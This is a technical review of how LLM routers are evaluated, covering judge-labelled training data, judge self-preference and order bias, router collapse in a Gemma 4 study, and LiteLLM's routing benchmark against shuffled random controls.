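Suppose the strong model's answer is better on 20 requests out of 100, and the two models are equally good on the other 80. The judge prefers the strong model on those 20, but also on 20 of the other 80, all requests for lists, because of how that model formats a list. Requests for lists are easy to recognise, so a router trained on the judge's verdicts might send exactly those 20 to the strong model. Measured by the judge's verdicts, the router would recover half the gap between the models with 20% of the calls, but it would recover none of the real gap. Sending a random 20% of requests to the strong model would recover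 20% of the real gap on average.

Three of the paper's results show that this can't be the whole explanation. The judge labels helped on GSM8K, which no judge graded, so they must contain some information about which model gets the right answer. The matrix factorization router halved the necessary GPT-4 calls on MT-Bench when it was trained only on human votes. Ong and colleagues also used the same routers, without retraining, to choose between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and between a large and a small Llama 3.1. To recover 80% of the gap, the best routers sent 36% of requests to Opus and 29% to the large Llama, compared with 72% and 76% for random assignment. GPT-4 wrote none of those answers, so a preference for its own text can't explain these gains.

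However, GPT-4's judgments determined both the training labels and the grades. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, for instance, the router learns to predict where the stronger model writes longer ones, which would raise the router's score with Claude or Llama too.

Ong and colleagues have another explanation for the differences between tests, which is that routers do better when the training requests resemble the test questions. They measured this by each question's similarity to its closest training request. Adding the judge-labelled data raised the average similarity by about the same amount on both tests, from 0.61 to 0.65 on MT-Bench and from 0.49 to 0.53 on GSM8K. Yet the four routers' mean gain in average PGR was about 0.21 on MT-Bench and 0.11 on GSM8K. One would expect a larger gain on MT-Bench if sharing a judge inflated that result, but the evidence is weak because much of the difference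 comes from the BERT router, which started from a very low score, and the causal LLM router gained more on GSM8K.

### Do judges favour their own text?

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this against an answer key. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answers against the others'. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two answers.

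DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, but its win rate based on the answer key was 66%. The weaker models underrated themselves. The three stronger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell sharply on pairs where their own answer was the wrong one.

Self-preference came partly from familiar wording. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, judges chose their own wrong answers less often. They then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer to remove all differences of style, but this made self-preference worse. With both answers in its own style, the judge favoured the one whose content it agreed with.

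*Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same bias between model families and didn't find it. The benchmark consists of questions about the state of office projects, most of which can be graded without a judge. For 58 questions that do need one, a GPT judge and a Claude judge each graded answers from five systems, four using a GPT model and one using Claude. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order. On project summaries, the Claude system led a basic GPT agent by 18.2 points under the GPT judge and by 12.2 under the Claude judge. If judges favoured their own families, the lead should have been larger under the Claude judge.

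The two studies can both be right because their judges had different information. Ding and colleagues' judges compared each answer with a reference answer, so their verdicts depended little on what they would have answered themselves. Mahbub and Feng's judges had the passage but not the correct choice. RouteLLM's labelling was closer to Mahbub and Feng's setup, since GPT-4 compared its own answers with Mixtral's on open-ended requests that had no answer key. The PULSE check is therefore reassuring about judges that have a reference answer, but it is little evidence that RouteLLM's 120,000 labels are reliable.

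### What a held-out judge cures

Regrading the MT-Bench answers with a held-out judge would be a useful test of RouteLLM. A held-out judge is a model that neither wrote the answers nor labelled the training data, and it preferably comes from a different model family. It can't favour its own answers, because none are being graded, and it doesn't automatically give a router higher scores for learning the labeller's preferences.

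A held-out judge can still share the labeller's mistakes. Models from different companies may make the same factual error or overrate the same confident tone, and Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment shows that agreement alone can sway a verdict. A held-out judge can also be more lenient towards one model than the other. Changing the judge also doesn't establish how good the answers are in absolute terms. In the PULSE check, the Claude judge scored every system's project summaries 9 to 15 points lower than the GPT judge did. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but a company that required a score of 50 would have accepted the Claude system using the GPT judge and rejected it using the Claude judge.

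A new grader also leaves the router's training labels as they were. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, show that pooling trusted labels with preference labels, as RouteLLM did, can bias the router however much data there is. They propose correcting the preference labels first. For each request q, let m(q) be the strong model's real advantage, as experts or an answer key would measure it, and let η(q) be its advantage according to voters or a judge. The correction is the difference:

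Δ(q) = m(q) − η(q)

The method uses a smaller set of trusted labels to estimate Δ for different kinds of request, then adds the matching estimate to each preference label before training. If the judge overrates the strong model by 0.2 on billing questions, Δ is −0.2 there, and a label of 1 (a win for the strong model) becomes 0.8. In the paper's experiments, this made routing more accurate.

### Learning from a verdict or copying a decision

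A frontier model can also train a router by making routing decisions for the router to copy. When GPT-4 labelled data for RouteLLM, it was judging existing answers and could read both before choosing. A model that decides where to send a request may not have seen any answers, in which case its decision is a prediction, and a router that copies its decisions faithfully will copy the wrong predictions too.

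*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of label and checked one against the other. Its system, TierMem, answers questions about long conversation histories, either from short summaries or by searching the full logs, which takes more computation. The same model writes the answer either way, so the router chooses the source of evidence, not the model. For example, if a summary has reduced "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences" and the user asks whether a snack is safe, the router should escalate to the logs because the summary leaves out the allergy.

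To build the labels, Zhu and colleagues tried both options on each training question. One LLM judge read the retrieved summaries alongside the correct answer and decided whether the summaries contained enough information to answer the question. Another compared the answer from the full logs with the correct one. The label was "answer" if the summaries were sufficient, and "escalate" if they weren't but the full logs led to the right answer. The researchers dropped questions on which both options failed.

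GPT-5, the teacher, then saw only the question and the summaries, and wrote its reasoning and a decision. Zhu and colleagues kept only the examples where the decision matched the label, and trained a small router to reproduce the reasoning and the decision. This filter stops the router from learning the teacher's known mistakes, but it probably also removes many of the hardest questions, since GPT-5 is most likely to be wrong on those. A second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the router based on the labels and penalized needless escalation.

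On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Share escalated | Share of hard questions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 0% | – |
| Router before training | 80.6% | 20.6% | 44.7% |
| After copying the filtered decisions | 83.1% | 38.2% | 65.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85.1% | 39.0% | 71.7% |
| Full logs only | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |

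The fully trained router had the same accuracy as GPT-4.1-mini prompted to make the same decisions. Zhu and colleagues report 54.1% fewer input tokens than with full logs, but that figure excludes the router's own input tokens. Including them reduces the saving to about 46%.

Both the labels and the accuracy in the table still depend on LLM judges. But the judges that made the labels were given the correct answer, unlike the GPT-4 judge that labelled RouteLLM's open-ended requests. A company could label old support requests the same way if it knew how each one should have been resolved.

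### Live votes and category labels

*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) presents a public platform that evaluates routers using people's judgments instead of an LLM judge's. Lai, Hu and Ye argue that fixed benchmarks miss much of what people want from an answer, such as the right tone or level of detail. A user sends a request and sets a budget, and each competing router picks a model that fits it. The two models with the most picks answer the request. The user sees both answers in random order, without the models' names or costs, and chooses one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The result applies to every router that picked either model.

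This method tests routers on live requests, and routers trained on a frontier model's labels are no longer graded by that same model. But it can overlook a good choice. If six routers pick model A, three pick B and one picks C, the user never sees C's answer, so the last router gets no credit even if C would have been best. Lai and colleagues report how often each router's choice reaches a vote, which at least shows how much evidence supports its score. The votes also record preference rather than correctness, as they do in Chatbot Arena.

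In *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, Johnson and Lee (2026) tested how well small language models sort requests into six categories, such as simple code or complex reasoning, which is a less direct measure of answer quality. In their intended design, a lookup table would then choose a model for each category. They decided in advance that a classifier must put at least 85% of requests in the right category and respond within two seconds for 95% of requests.

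No model met both the 85% accuracy target and the time limit. In a randomised experiment on artificial traffic, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model included for comparison, got 83.0% right but took 2.3 seconds, which exceeded the time limit. Qwen-2.5-3B, the best of the small models, got 79.3% right, compared with 78.3% in an earlier test on identical hardware. Both tests used only 60 different requests, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way, too wide to tell whether either model's true accuracy is above or below 85%.

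The experiment never graded the answers that the chosen models would have written, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether those answers were adequate. Johnson and Lee acknowledge that a router can correctly label a request as complex code and still send it to a model that writes inadequate code.

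## The Gemma 4 routing study: judge scores against answer keys

The GPT-4 judge behind RouteLLM labelled open-ended requests that have no answer key, so nobody could count its mistakes. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (May 2026), Saloni Garg and Amit Sagtani used a similar labelling process, with a judge grading four models' answers to 51,689 requests. They also checked the answers to nearly 20,000 of those requests, which were exam questions, against answer keys. The judge underestimated the benefit of the strongest model by 13 points on one benchmark and overestimated it by 10 on another. Routers trained on the judge's labels sent almost everything to the cheapest model, but there is little evidence that the judge's errors caused this.

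### Four models, one judge and two answer keys

The four models belong to Gemma 4, a family of open models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), E2B has an effective size of 2.3 billion parameters, E4B has 4.5 billion and 31B has 31 billion. 26B-A4B stores 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, so it runs about as fast as E4B. Garg and Sagtani measured median response times of 1.7 seconds for E2B, 2.7 for E4B, 2.8 for 26B-A4B and 10.6 for 31B.

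About 31,000 of the requests are chat messages and instructions from the ShareGPT and Alpaca datasets. Another 420 are programming problems. The rest are multiple-choice questions, 9,951 from MMLU and 10,000 from MedQA, a medical exam dataset.

The judge was 26B-A4B, which was also one of the candidates. It gave 0 to an incorrect or unhelpful answer, 1 to a partly correct or incomplete one, and 2 to one that was correct and complete. Only a 2 counted as a pass. For MMLU and MedQA, a program also extracted the letter each model chose and compared it with the answer key.

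Garg and Sagtani don't publish the judge's prompt or say whether it included the correct letter. Including it could make a large difference. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a finding from VerifyBench, a test set for judges, that withholding the reference answer lowers judges' accuracy by 5 to 18 points.

### How a wrong verdict changes a routing label

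The routing label for each request is the cheapest model that scored 2, or "none" if no model did. Suppose E2B and E4B get an exam question wrong and the two larger models get it right. The label should be 26B-A4B. The table shows what happens if the judge makes a mistake.

| Judge's mistake | Label | What a router would learn |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 26B-A4B | The cheapest route to a right answer |
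| Passes E2B's wrong answer | E2B | To send such questions to a model that fails |
| Fails 26B-A4B's right answer | 31B | To spend nearly four times as long on them |
| Fails both right answers | None | That no model can answer them |
| Fails only 31B's right answer | 26B-A4B | The cheapest route, as before |

A judge that passes wrong answers therefore moves labels towards cheaper models, while one that fails right answers moves them towards more expensive models or removes them. Garg and Sagtani write that on MMLU, when the judge fails a right answer from 31B, the question gets the label E2B. But their labelling rule gives that label only if E2B passed, and then the verdict on 31B makes no difference.

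### Pass rates by judge and by key

The table compares the share of answers that the judge passed with the share that matched the key. (The differences come from unrounded figures.)

| Model | MMLU, judge | MMLU, key | Difference | MedQA, judge | MedQA, key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 42.4% | 53.2% | −10.9 | 38.1% | 42.9% | −4.8 |
| E4B | 47.3% | 62.1% | −14.9 | 50.8% | 59.0% | −8.2 |
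| 26B-A4B | 54.5% | 77.0% | −22.6 | 84.4% | 78.4% | +5.9 |
| 31B | 58.3% | 82.1% | −23.8 | 88.8% | 83.3% | +5.5 |
| Gain from E2B to 31B | 15.9 | 28.9 | −13.0 | 50.7 | 40.4 | +10.3 |

The judge ranked the four models correctly on both benchmarks. But to decide whether 31B is worth its cost, a company needs to know the size of the gain. 31B's gain on MedQA was more than three times its gain on MMLU by the judge's scores, but 1.4 times by the answer keys.

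### Why the MMLU gap grows with the model

The judge's score falls further below the key as the models improve, which might look like a bias against the larger ones. A formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggests a simpler explanation:

share passed = sensitivity × share right + (1 − specificity) × share wrong

Suppose the judge passes 68% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. It would then pass 0.68 × 82.1 + 0.13 × 17.9, or about 58.2%, of 31B's answers, and it actually passed 58.3%. The same two rates reproduce the results for the other three models to within a point. The gap between accuracy and the judge's pass rate grows for better models because they produce more right answers, and the judge fails 32% of those.

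Those rates also explain why the gain shrank. Each extra right answer raises the judge's score by only 0.68 − 0.13 = 0.55, so a gain of 28.9 becomes 15.9. Other combinations of error rates could produce the same totals, and Garg and Sagtani don't publish the counts of wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers that would show which combination is correct.

On MedQA, the gap between models grew from 40.4 points under the answer key to 50.7 under the judge. A judge with the same error rates for every model can shrink such a gap but can't widen it, so this judge's error rates must have differed between models in a way that favoured the larger ones.

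### Why the judge passed wrong medical answers

The judge gave full marks to 88.8% of the 31B model's MedQA answers, but only 83.3% had the right letter. Even if it gave full marks to every right answer, it must also have given them to about a third of the wrong ones.

Garg and Sagtani attribute this to style. In their account, the larger models write confident, well-organised medical prose, and the judge scores it above the small models' less fluent answers without checking the conclusion. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to have the judge grade the same wrong choice in polished and in clumsy prose.

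The judge may also have passed wrong answers because it would have given the same ones. As a candidate, the same model chose the wrong letter on 21.6% of MedQA questions. If it graded without seeing the key, it would tend to pass an answer from 31B that repeated its own mistake. The smaller models make many more mistakes, including on questions the judge can answer correctly, where it can catch them. This would fit Mahbub and Feng's finding that judges favour answers whose content matches their own.

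The judge's preference for its own text seems to have mattered less. It overrated its own MedQA answers by 5.9 points and 31B's by 5.5, and on MMLU it graded its own answers about as strictly as the other models'.

### Truncated answers and missing letters

Garg and Sagtani limited answers to 256 tokens on MMLU and 512 on MedQA, which cut off 65% of answers on MMLU and 57% on MedQA. An incomplete answer scores 1 under the rubric, but the answer key requires only the right letter. The judge could therefore follow its instructions and still fail an answer with the right letter.

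Truncation did less damage than those percentages suggest. On MMLU, the program found no letter in an average of about 9% of answers across the four models, so it found one in at least 86% of the truncated answers. Either the models usually gave their choice before explaining it, or the program sometimes picked up a letter from a model's discussion of the options, which would introduce errors into the key-based scores too. On MedQA, the judge gave less than full marks to about 34% of answers, so at least 39% of the truncated ones got full marks. Garg and Sagtani don't report separate scores for complete and truncated answers, so their results don't show how much of the 23.8-point gap comes from the token limit.

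The same judge passed 81.0% of the answers that Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, gave to a sample of MMLU questions. It could not have passed that many if it failed about a third of all right answers. So the judge was stricter with Gemma's answers, perhaps because of their length. Garg and Sagtani conclude that about 80–82% of MMLU questions are really solvable, but they do so by comparing this 81.0%, which comes from the judge, with the 82.1% that 31B scored against the answer key.

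The obvious test is to run the models again with a higher limit. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut truncation from 9.6% to 3.2% and failures to extract an answer from 9.8% to 3.3%. But the set of questions that counted as difficult changed no more than it did between two runs with the same limit. A higher limit can also change scores dramatically. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test with a limit of five tokens, which the model's provider rejected as too low. The grading program searched the error messages for letters and reported 0.3% accuracy. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

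A complete answer can still be marked wrong because of its format. In *CleanScore* (2026), two Qwen models used the expected answer phrase on only 2.7% and 8.8% of maths problems, because they usually put the result in a box. *CleanScore* reran the test with a higher token limit and a program that also recognised boxes, and reported the new scores beside the old ones.

The program found no answer letter in 12.4% of E2B's MMLU answers and 5.4% of 31B's, and Garg and Sagtani left those answers out of the key-based scores. Counting them as wrong would lower E2B's score from 53.2% to 46.6%, about 4 points above the judge's figure, and 31B's to 77.7%. The gain from using 31B would then be 31.1 points on MMLU and 42.1 on MedQA. The judge's estimates of both gains would still be wrong in the same directions, but much of the gap between its MMLU score for E2B and the key-based score comes from excluding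 those answers.

### Questions that no model solved

The "unsolvability ceiling" in the paper's title is the share of requests that no model in the pool can answer correctly. According to the judge, every Gemma model failed on 17.0% of all requests, 20.5% of MMLU questions and 3.0% of MedQA questions. Garg and Sagtani compare the MMLU and MedQA figures with answer-key figures of 17.9% and 16.7%, and conclude that the judge overstates unsolvability on MMLU and understates it on MedQA.

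However, the key-based figures count every question that 31B got wrong. A smaller model may have answered some of those correctly, so the share that all four missed could be much lower. The MMLU conclusion still holds because the true share can't exceed 17.9%, at least among answers with a readable letter, but the MedQA conclusion doesn't follow because 16.7% is only an upper limit.

The paper treats the other 83.0% of requests, which at least one model passed, as the most that a router could get right. Lucky guesses raise this limit. If four models each guess independently on a four-option question, there is a 68% chance that at least one is right. A judge's errors also raise it, because each extra model adds another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, compared the chance that any of 11 models answers correctly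 with the best chance from choosing one model in advance. On difficult science questions, the first figure was 5.1 points higher, or up to 6.6 with a different scoring method. A router that picks one model per question cannot close that gap, however good its labels are.

### Why the routers always chose the cheapest model

Garg and Sagtani trained three routers on 12,000 Alpaca instructions and tested them on another 3,000. The label was E2B for 79.3% of these requests, E4B for 10.0%, 26B-A4B for 6.5% and 31B for 4.2%. The paper also gives 79.3% as E2B's share of all solvable requests, but its table implies about 61% (26,016 of 42,879).

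| Router | Agreement with labels | Share of other models' requests found |
|---|---|---|
| Always E2B | 79.3% | 0% |
| Logistic regression on length, punctuation and question words | 79.27% | 0% |
| Small neural network on the same features | 79.30% | 0% |
| DistilBERT, reading the request | 79.40% | 0–3.6% |
| Random numbers instead of features | 79.30% | 0% |
| Shuffled labels | 79.30% | 0% |
| Class-balanced training | 41.6% | 9–55% |

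This is router collapse, where the router's choice no longer depends on the request. Standard training rewards agreement with the labels, and a router that always chooses E2B already agrees with 79.3% of them. A clue in the request would make 31B the more likely label only if it were about 19 times as common among requests labelled 31B as among those labelled E2B (79.3 divided by 4.2). Length and punctuation are rarely that informative.

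Two controls tested whether the routers had learned anything else. One replaced the features with random numbers, so the router had no information about the request. The other shuffled the labels, which kept their proportions but removed any connection with the requests. Both gave the same result as the real data. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the label proportions alone caused the collapse. The controls show that unbalanced labels are enough to cause it when the features carry no information. But a router with better features might have found the harder requests despite the imbalance, so the weak features were also partly responsible.

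With class-balanced training, which gives errors on rare labels more weight, the router correctly identified 54.8% of the requests labelled 31B, but only 13.3% of those labelled E4B and 9.3% of those labelled 26B-A4B. It also sent more than half of the requests labelled E2B, or 42% of all requests, to larger models. Garg and Sagtani take these results as proof that the task is learnable, but the router's average recall across the four labels was 31%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

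The study also reports a final training loss of 1.484. Lower is better, so this is worse than giving all four models equal probability, which yields a loss of 1.386. The study nevertheless describes 1.386 as a floor and 1.484 as barely above it.

Other routers ignore differences between requests in less extreme ways. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers and found that most sent nearly all the questions from one benchmark, easy or hard, to a single model. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that routers chose the model with the best overall record far too often, even on questions where other models did better.

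### What the collapse cost

Agreement with the labels is a poor guide to answer quality. On Alpaca, always choosing 31B would match only 4.2% of the labels, yet the judge passed 72.5% of 31B's answers and 66.4% of E2B's. Collapsing to E2B therefore lowered the judge's pass rate by 6.1 points compared with using 31B for everything, but E2B answered more than six times as fast, a tradeoff some companies would accept.

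On MedQA the loss is much larger. Garg and Sagtani put it at 44 points by comparing the router's 39.2% with the 83.3% that 31B scored against the answer key. But the 39.2% appears to be the router's agreement with the labels, since E2B is the label for 39.3% of the MedQA questions that some model passed. Scored against the answer key, sending every question to E2B gets 42.9%, which is 40.4 points below 31B.

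The judge's errors on MedQA can't have caused this loss, because the routers never trained on MedQA or MMLU. All their labels came from Alpaca, which has no answer key, so nobody knows how many are wrong. According to the paper's abstract, collapse leads to an "opportunity cost" of 13 to 17 points in routing performance. The 13 is the difference between the judge's and the answer key's estimates of the gain on MMLU, and the 17 is an allowance for truncation, so neither figure comes from comparing two routers.

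### What correct labels would change

Garg and Sagtani recommend key-based labels but didn't retrain a router on them. These labels would be more accurate but no more balanced on the two benchmarks with keys, so a router trained on them could still collapse. A question is labelled E2B whenever E2B passes, and the judge underrated E2B on both benchmarks. Using the keys would therefore raise the share of questions labelled E2B from 42.4% to 53.2% on MMLU and from 38.1% to 42.9% on MedQA. Both shares would still rise if answers without a readable letter counted as wrong.

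Labels based on multiple-choice keys also include lucky guesses. According to *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), whether a small model solves a four-option question depends partly on chance. If E2B guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 53.2% on MMLU means that it knows about 38% of the answers and guesses another 16% correctly. Nearly three in ten of the questions labeled as solved would then be lucky guesses.

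*Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce this noise. The method groups similar questions and splits each label among the models that answered correctly, giving more weight to those that did well across the group. A model that usually fails on such questions therefore gets little weight for one lucky guess. The method is designed to pick the most accurate model, so a company that wants to save money would also have to consider price.

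Garg and Sagtani turned off Gemma 4's reasoning mode, so the size of the gains may differ in a service that lets models reason before answering. Google DeepMind reports that, with reasoning on, E2B scores 60.0% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That is higher than the 53.2% E2B scored on ordinary MMLU in this study.

Garg and Sagtani recommend detecting medical and other knowledge-heavy requests and sending them to 26B-A4B by default. This avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require a label for each question. On MedQA, it would raise accuracy against the answer key from 42.9% to 78.4%, and 26B-A4B's median response takes only about a second longer than E2B's.

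## The LiteLLM benchmark: testing whether a router beats random assignment

In the Gemma 4 study, routers did no better with real features than with random numbers. The developers of LiteLLM, open-source software that companies use to reach models from many providers, ran a similar check on two of their own routers. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* reports that only one beat random assignment. However, the random baseline used models in the same proportions as the router that failed to beat it, so it was a fair test only of that router.

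### Every strategy chooses from the same answers

The benchmark has 300 prompts: 120 chat messages from WildChat-1M (a collection of real ChatGPT conversations), 90 maths and multiple-choice questions with answer keys, and 90 programming tasks from BigCodeBench. Three Gemini models each answered every prompt once. The cheap model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the middle one was Gemini 3 Flash. LiteLLM doesn't name the flagship, but its relative price fits Gemini 3.1 Pro.

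LiteLLM stored these 900 answers and scored each strategy on the answers from the models it chose. Two strategies that send a prompt to the same model get the same answer and grade, so their scores can differ only if they choose different models. LiteLLM used a separate set of 100 prompts for tuning.

Storing one answer per model hides how much a model's answers vary between runs. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran the same models on the same questions twice, and 5.37% of the 4,116 grades changed. At that rate, a rerun would change about five of a model's 90 grades, so a lead of one or two correct answers is weak evidence that one model is better.

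An LLM judge from another provider compared each strategy's answers with the flagship's, with the models' identities hidden. LiteLLM ran each comparison in both orders and recorded conflicting verdicts as ties. A router that picks the flagship automatically ties with it, so the flagship's own win rate is 50%. A program also checked the answers to the 90 questions that had answer keys.

### Two routers and a shuffled control

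LiteLLM's *Semantic Auto Router (deprecated)* explains that the semantic router compares the embedding of a request with those of example phrases for each model. If the closest example is similar enough, its model gets the request. Otherwise the request goes to a default model. In this test the default was apparently the flagship, since raising the similarity threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the flagship's share of requests from 38% to 52%.

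The rule-based router adds up points for features such as length, code-related words and phrases like "step by step". LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing* lists these features and their weights. The complaint about the double bill has almost none of them, so it would probably go to the cheapest model.

A router's score depends on how many prompts it sends to each model and which ones. The shuffled control gives each model the same number of prompts as the router does, but assigns them at random. If a router sends 60 prompts to the cheap model, 200 to the middle one and 40 to the flagship, its control randomly splits the same 300 prompts into groups of those sizes. A router that makes useful decisions should score higher than its control at about the same cost.

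| Strategy | Win rate against flagship (95% interval) | Correct, of 90 | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flagship | 50.0% | 82 | $9.32 | – |
| Semantic router, threshold 0.3 | 48.2% (45.8–50.5) | 82 | $4.89 | 47.5% |
| Semantic router, threshold 0.2 | 46.8% (44.0–49.5) | 82 | $3.89 | 58.2% |
| Always cheap | 43.7% (40.0–47.5) | 81 | $0.25 | 97.4% |
| Rule-based router, fitted | 41.5% (38.0–45.0) | 71 | $3.89 | 58.3% |
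| Rule-based router, default | 39.8% (36.0–43.7) | 76 | $2.05 | 78.0% |
| Shuffled control | 39.2% (35.7–42.7) | 68 | $3.78 | 59.4% |

LiteLLM's control assigned models at random, in the same proportions as the fitted rule-based router. The router beat the control by 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −0.2 to 4.8, so the router's decisions may have added nothing.

Results on the training prompts suggest why. LiteLLM checked whether the rules gave higher scores to prompts on which the cheap model's answer was worse than the flagship's. Given one such prompt and one that the cheap model handled well enough, the rules ranked them correctly 52.4% of the time, and only 42.0% on chat. The rules sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheap model, which was good enough for only half of them, and 97% of code prompts to the middle model, which did worse overall than the cheap model.

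### The semantic router needs its own control

The semantic router beat the shuffled control by 7.7 points at threshold 0.2 (interval 3.8 to 11.5) and by 9.0 at threshold 0.3 (5.3 to 12.7). LiteLLM concludes that semantic routing added measurable value. But the control kept the rule-based router's tendency to send most prompts to the middle model, the worst of the three. Always using the cheap model beats that control by 4.5 points.

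A fair control would copy the semantic router's own mix. At threshold 0.2, the flagship got 38% of prompts. If the rest went to the cheap model, which would fit the router's total cost, random assignment would score on average

0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 43.7% = 46.1%

The semantic router scored 46.8%. At threshold 0.3, the router scored 48.2%, compared with 47.0% for random assignment. Both leads are small compared with the router's margin of error. On the questions with answer keys, a random mix would get about 81 right, and the router got 82. The semantic router clearly did better than the rule-based one at the same price, but possibly only by avoiding the middle model.

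Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, tested four open-source routers. Three sent all or nearly all tasks to one model. The fourth, vLLM Semantic Router, varied its choices, so they compared it on four benchmarks with random assignment that used the models in the same proportions. The router scored 1.9, 1.0 and 0.3 points higher on three benchmarks and 5.2 points lower on the other, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

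One of the near-constant routers was Aurelio Semantic Router. LiteLLM's semantic router uses the same library, according to the *v1.74.9-stable* release notes. Kumar and Saminathan gave Aurelio only three example phrases per price level. It fell back on its default model for 65% to 100% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so its results mostly measured that model.

Wang and colleagues used a tougher baseline, a random mix of two models chosen for their value for money. None of the 14 commercial router settings they tested beat it at the same cost, and the worst fell 10.5 points short.

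LiteLLM now marks its semantic router as deprecated, although it is the recommended starting point in the benchmark. The replacement offers several ways to classify requests and uses rule-based scoring by default.

### What the always-cheap result shows about the judge

The cheap model got 81 of the 90 checkable questions right and the flagship got 82, yet the cheap model's win rate across all 300 prompts was only 43.7%. The cheap model may be worse on the other 210 prompts, which are chat and code, so the low win rate doesn't prove that the judge favours the flagship.

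If the judge followed the answer key perfectly on the 90 questions, the cheap model would have a win rate of 49.4% there, because it got one fewer correct answer than the flagship. It would need to average 41.3% on chat and code to reach 43.7% overall, which is quite possible. A judge that favoured the flagship's style on every kind of prompt could produce the same total. Publishing the win rate for the 90 questions alone would help separate these explanations, because a figure well below 49.4% would show that the judge was rewarding something other than correctness.

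The flagship answered 82 of the 90 questions correctly and the cheap model 81, which also doesn't prove that they are equally good at such questions. If the two models missed entirely different questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points. Still, a service that answers only questions like these would have little reason to pay 37 times as much for the flagship, or to run a router.

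### Verdicts that depend on answer order

The judge reversed its preference on 32% of pairs when LiteLLM swapped the order of the answers. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested whether such reversals are just random variation. They had four small open models judge pairs from JudgeBench, each with one right and one wrong answer. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the question with the answers in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

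Across all 534 pairs, the judge's first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time when swapping the answers reversed it, about the same as guessing. When the verdict stayed the same, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. Recording a reversal as a tie is therefore reasonable, since the judge showed no reliable preference. But a tie doesn't mean the answers are equally good, because every pair contained a wrong answer.

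Such ties pull win rates towards 50%. If the judge reverses itself on a share r of pairs and w is the win rate on the others, then

reported win rate = r × 50% + (1 − r) × w

If r were 32% for the comparison between the cheap model and the flagship, the reported 43.7% would correspond to 40.7% on the remaining pairs. With the least reliable judge possible, one that reversed every verdict, every strategy would score 50% and the benchmark would show no loss of quality.

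Judges differ widely in how often they reverse a verdict when the order of the answers is swapped, and LiteLLM doesn't name the judge it used. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on pairs of summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for 142 pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5's did for 908. In 794 of those 908, Haiku chose whichever summary came second.

Counting ties differently can also change a headline result. LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* describes a later test on 143 live replies, in which a router "matched or beat" the current model 88.1% of the time. That figure combines 9.8% wins with 78.3% ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the figure is 49.0%.

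### Why 90% agreement doesn't carry over to chat

According to the benchmark, the judge agreed with the answer key on 90% of the checkable questions. LiteLLM doesn't explain how it counted ties, which could greatly affect that figure. The cheap model and the flagship were both right on at least 73 of the 90 questions. If a tie counts as agreement when both models are right, a judge that always declared a tie would agree with the key at least 81% of the time.

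Even if the 90% is sound, it applies to questions where the judge can work out the answer and compare, which it can't do for the tone or usefulness of a chat reply. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers on several criteria. On task quality, the most checkable criterion, agreement between models and people was 88% of the agreement among the people themselves. On two subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66%.

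Chat makes up 40% of LiteLLM's prompts, so a large part of every win rate depends on judge verdicts that nobody checked. The judge also graded the code without running it, although BigCodeBench supplies tests. Running those tests would have doubled the number of mechanically checked prompts from 90 to 180.

### How reasoning made the middle model expensive

In the benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash, the middle model, cost 14.1 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the cheapest, even though its list price per output token is only twice as high. Google charges $1.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $3 for Gemini 3 Flash and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

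The output price also applies to thinking tokens, the text that a model generates while reasoning before it answers. The middle model produced 981,308 thinking tokens and the cheap model none. At $3 per million, those tokens accounted for $2.94 of the middle model's bill of about $3.48. The remaining $0.54 is 2.2 times the cheap model's bill, close to the ratio of their list prices. The flagship used only 581,883 thinking tokens, so it cost 2.7 times as much as the middle model instead of four times.

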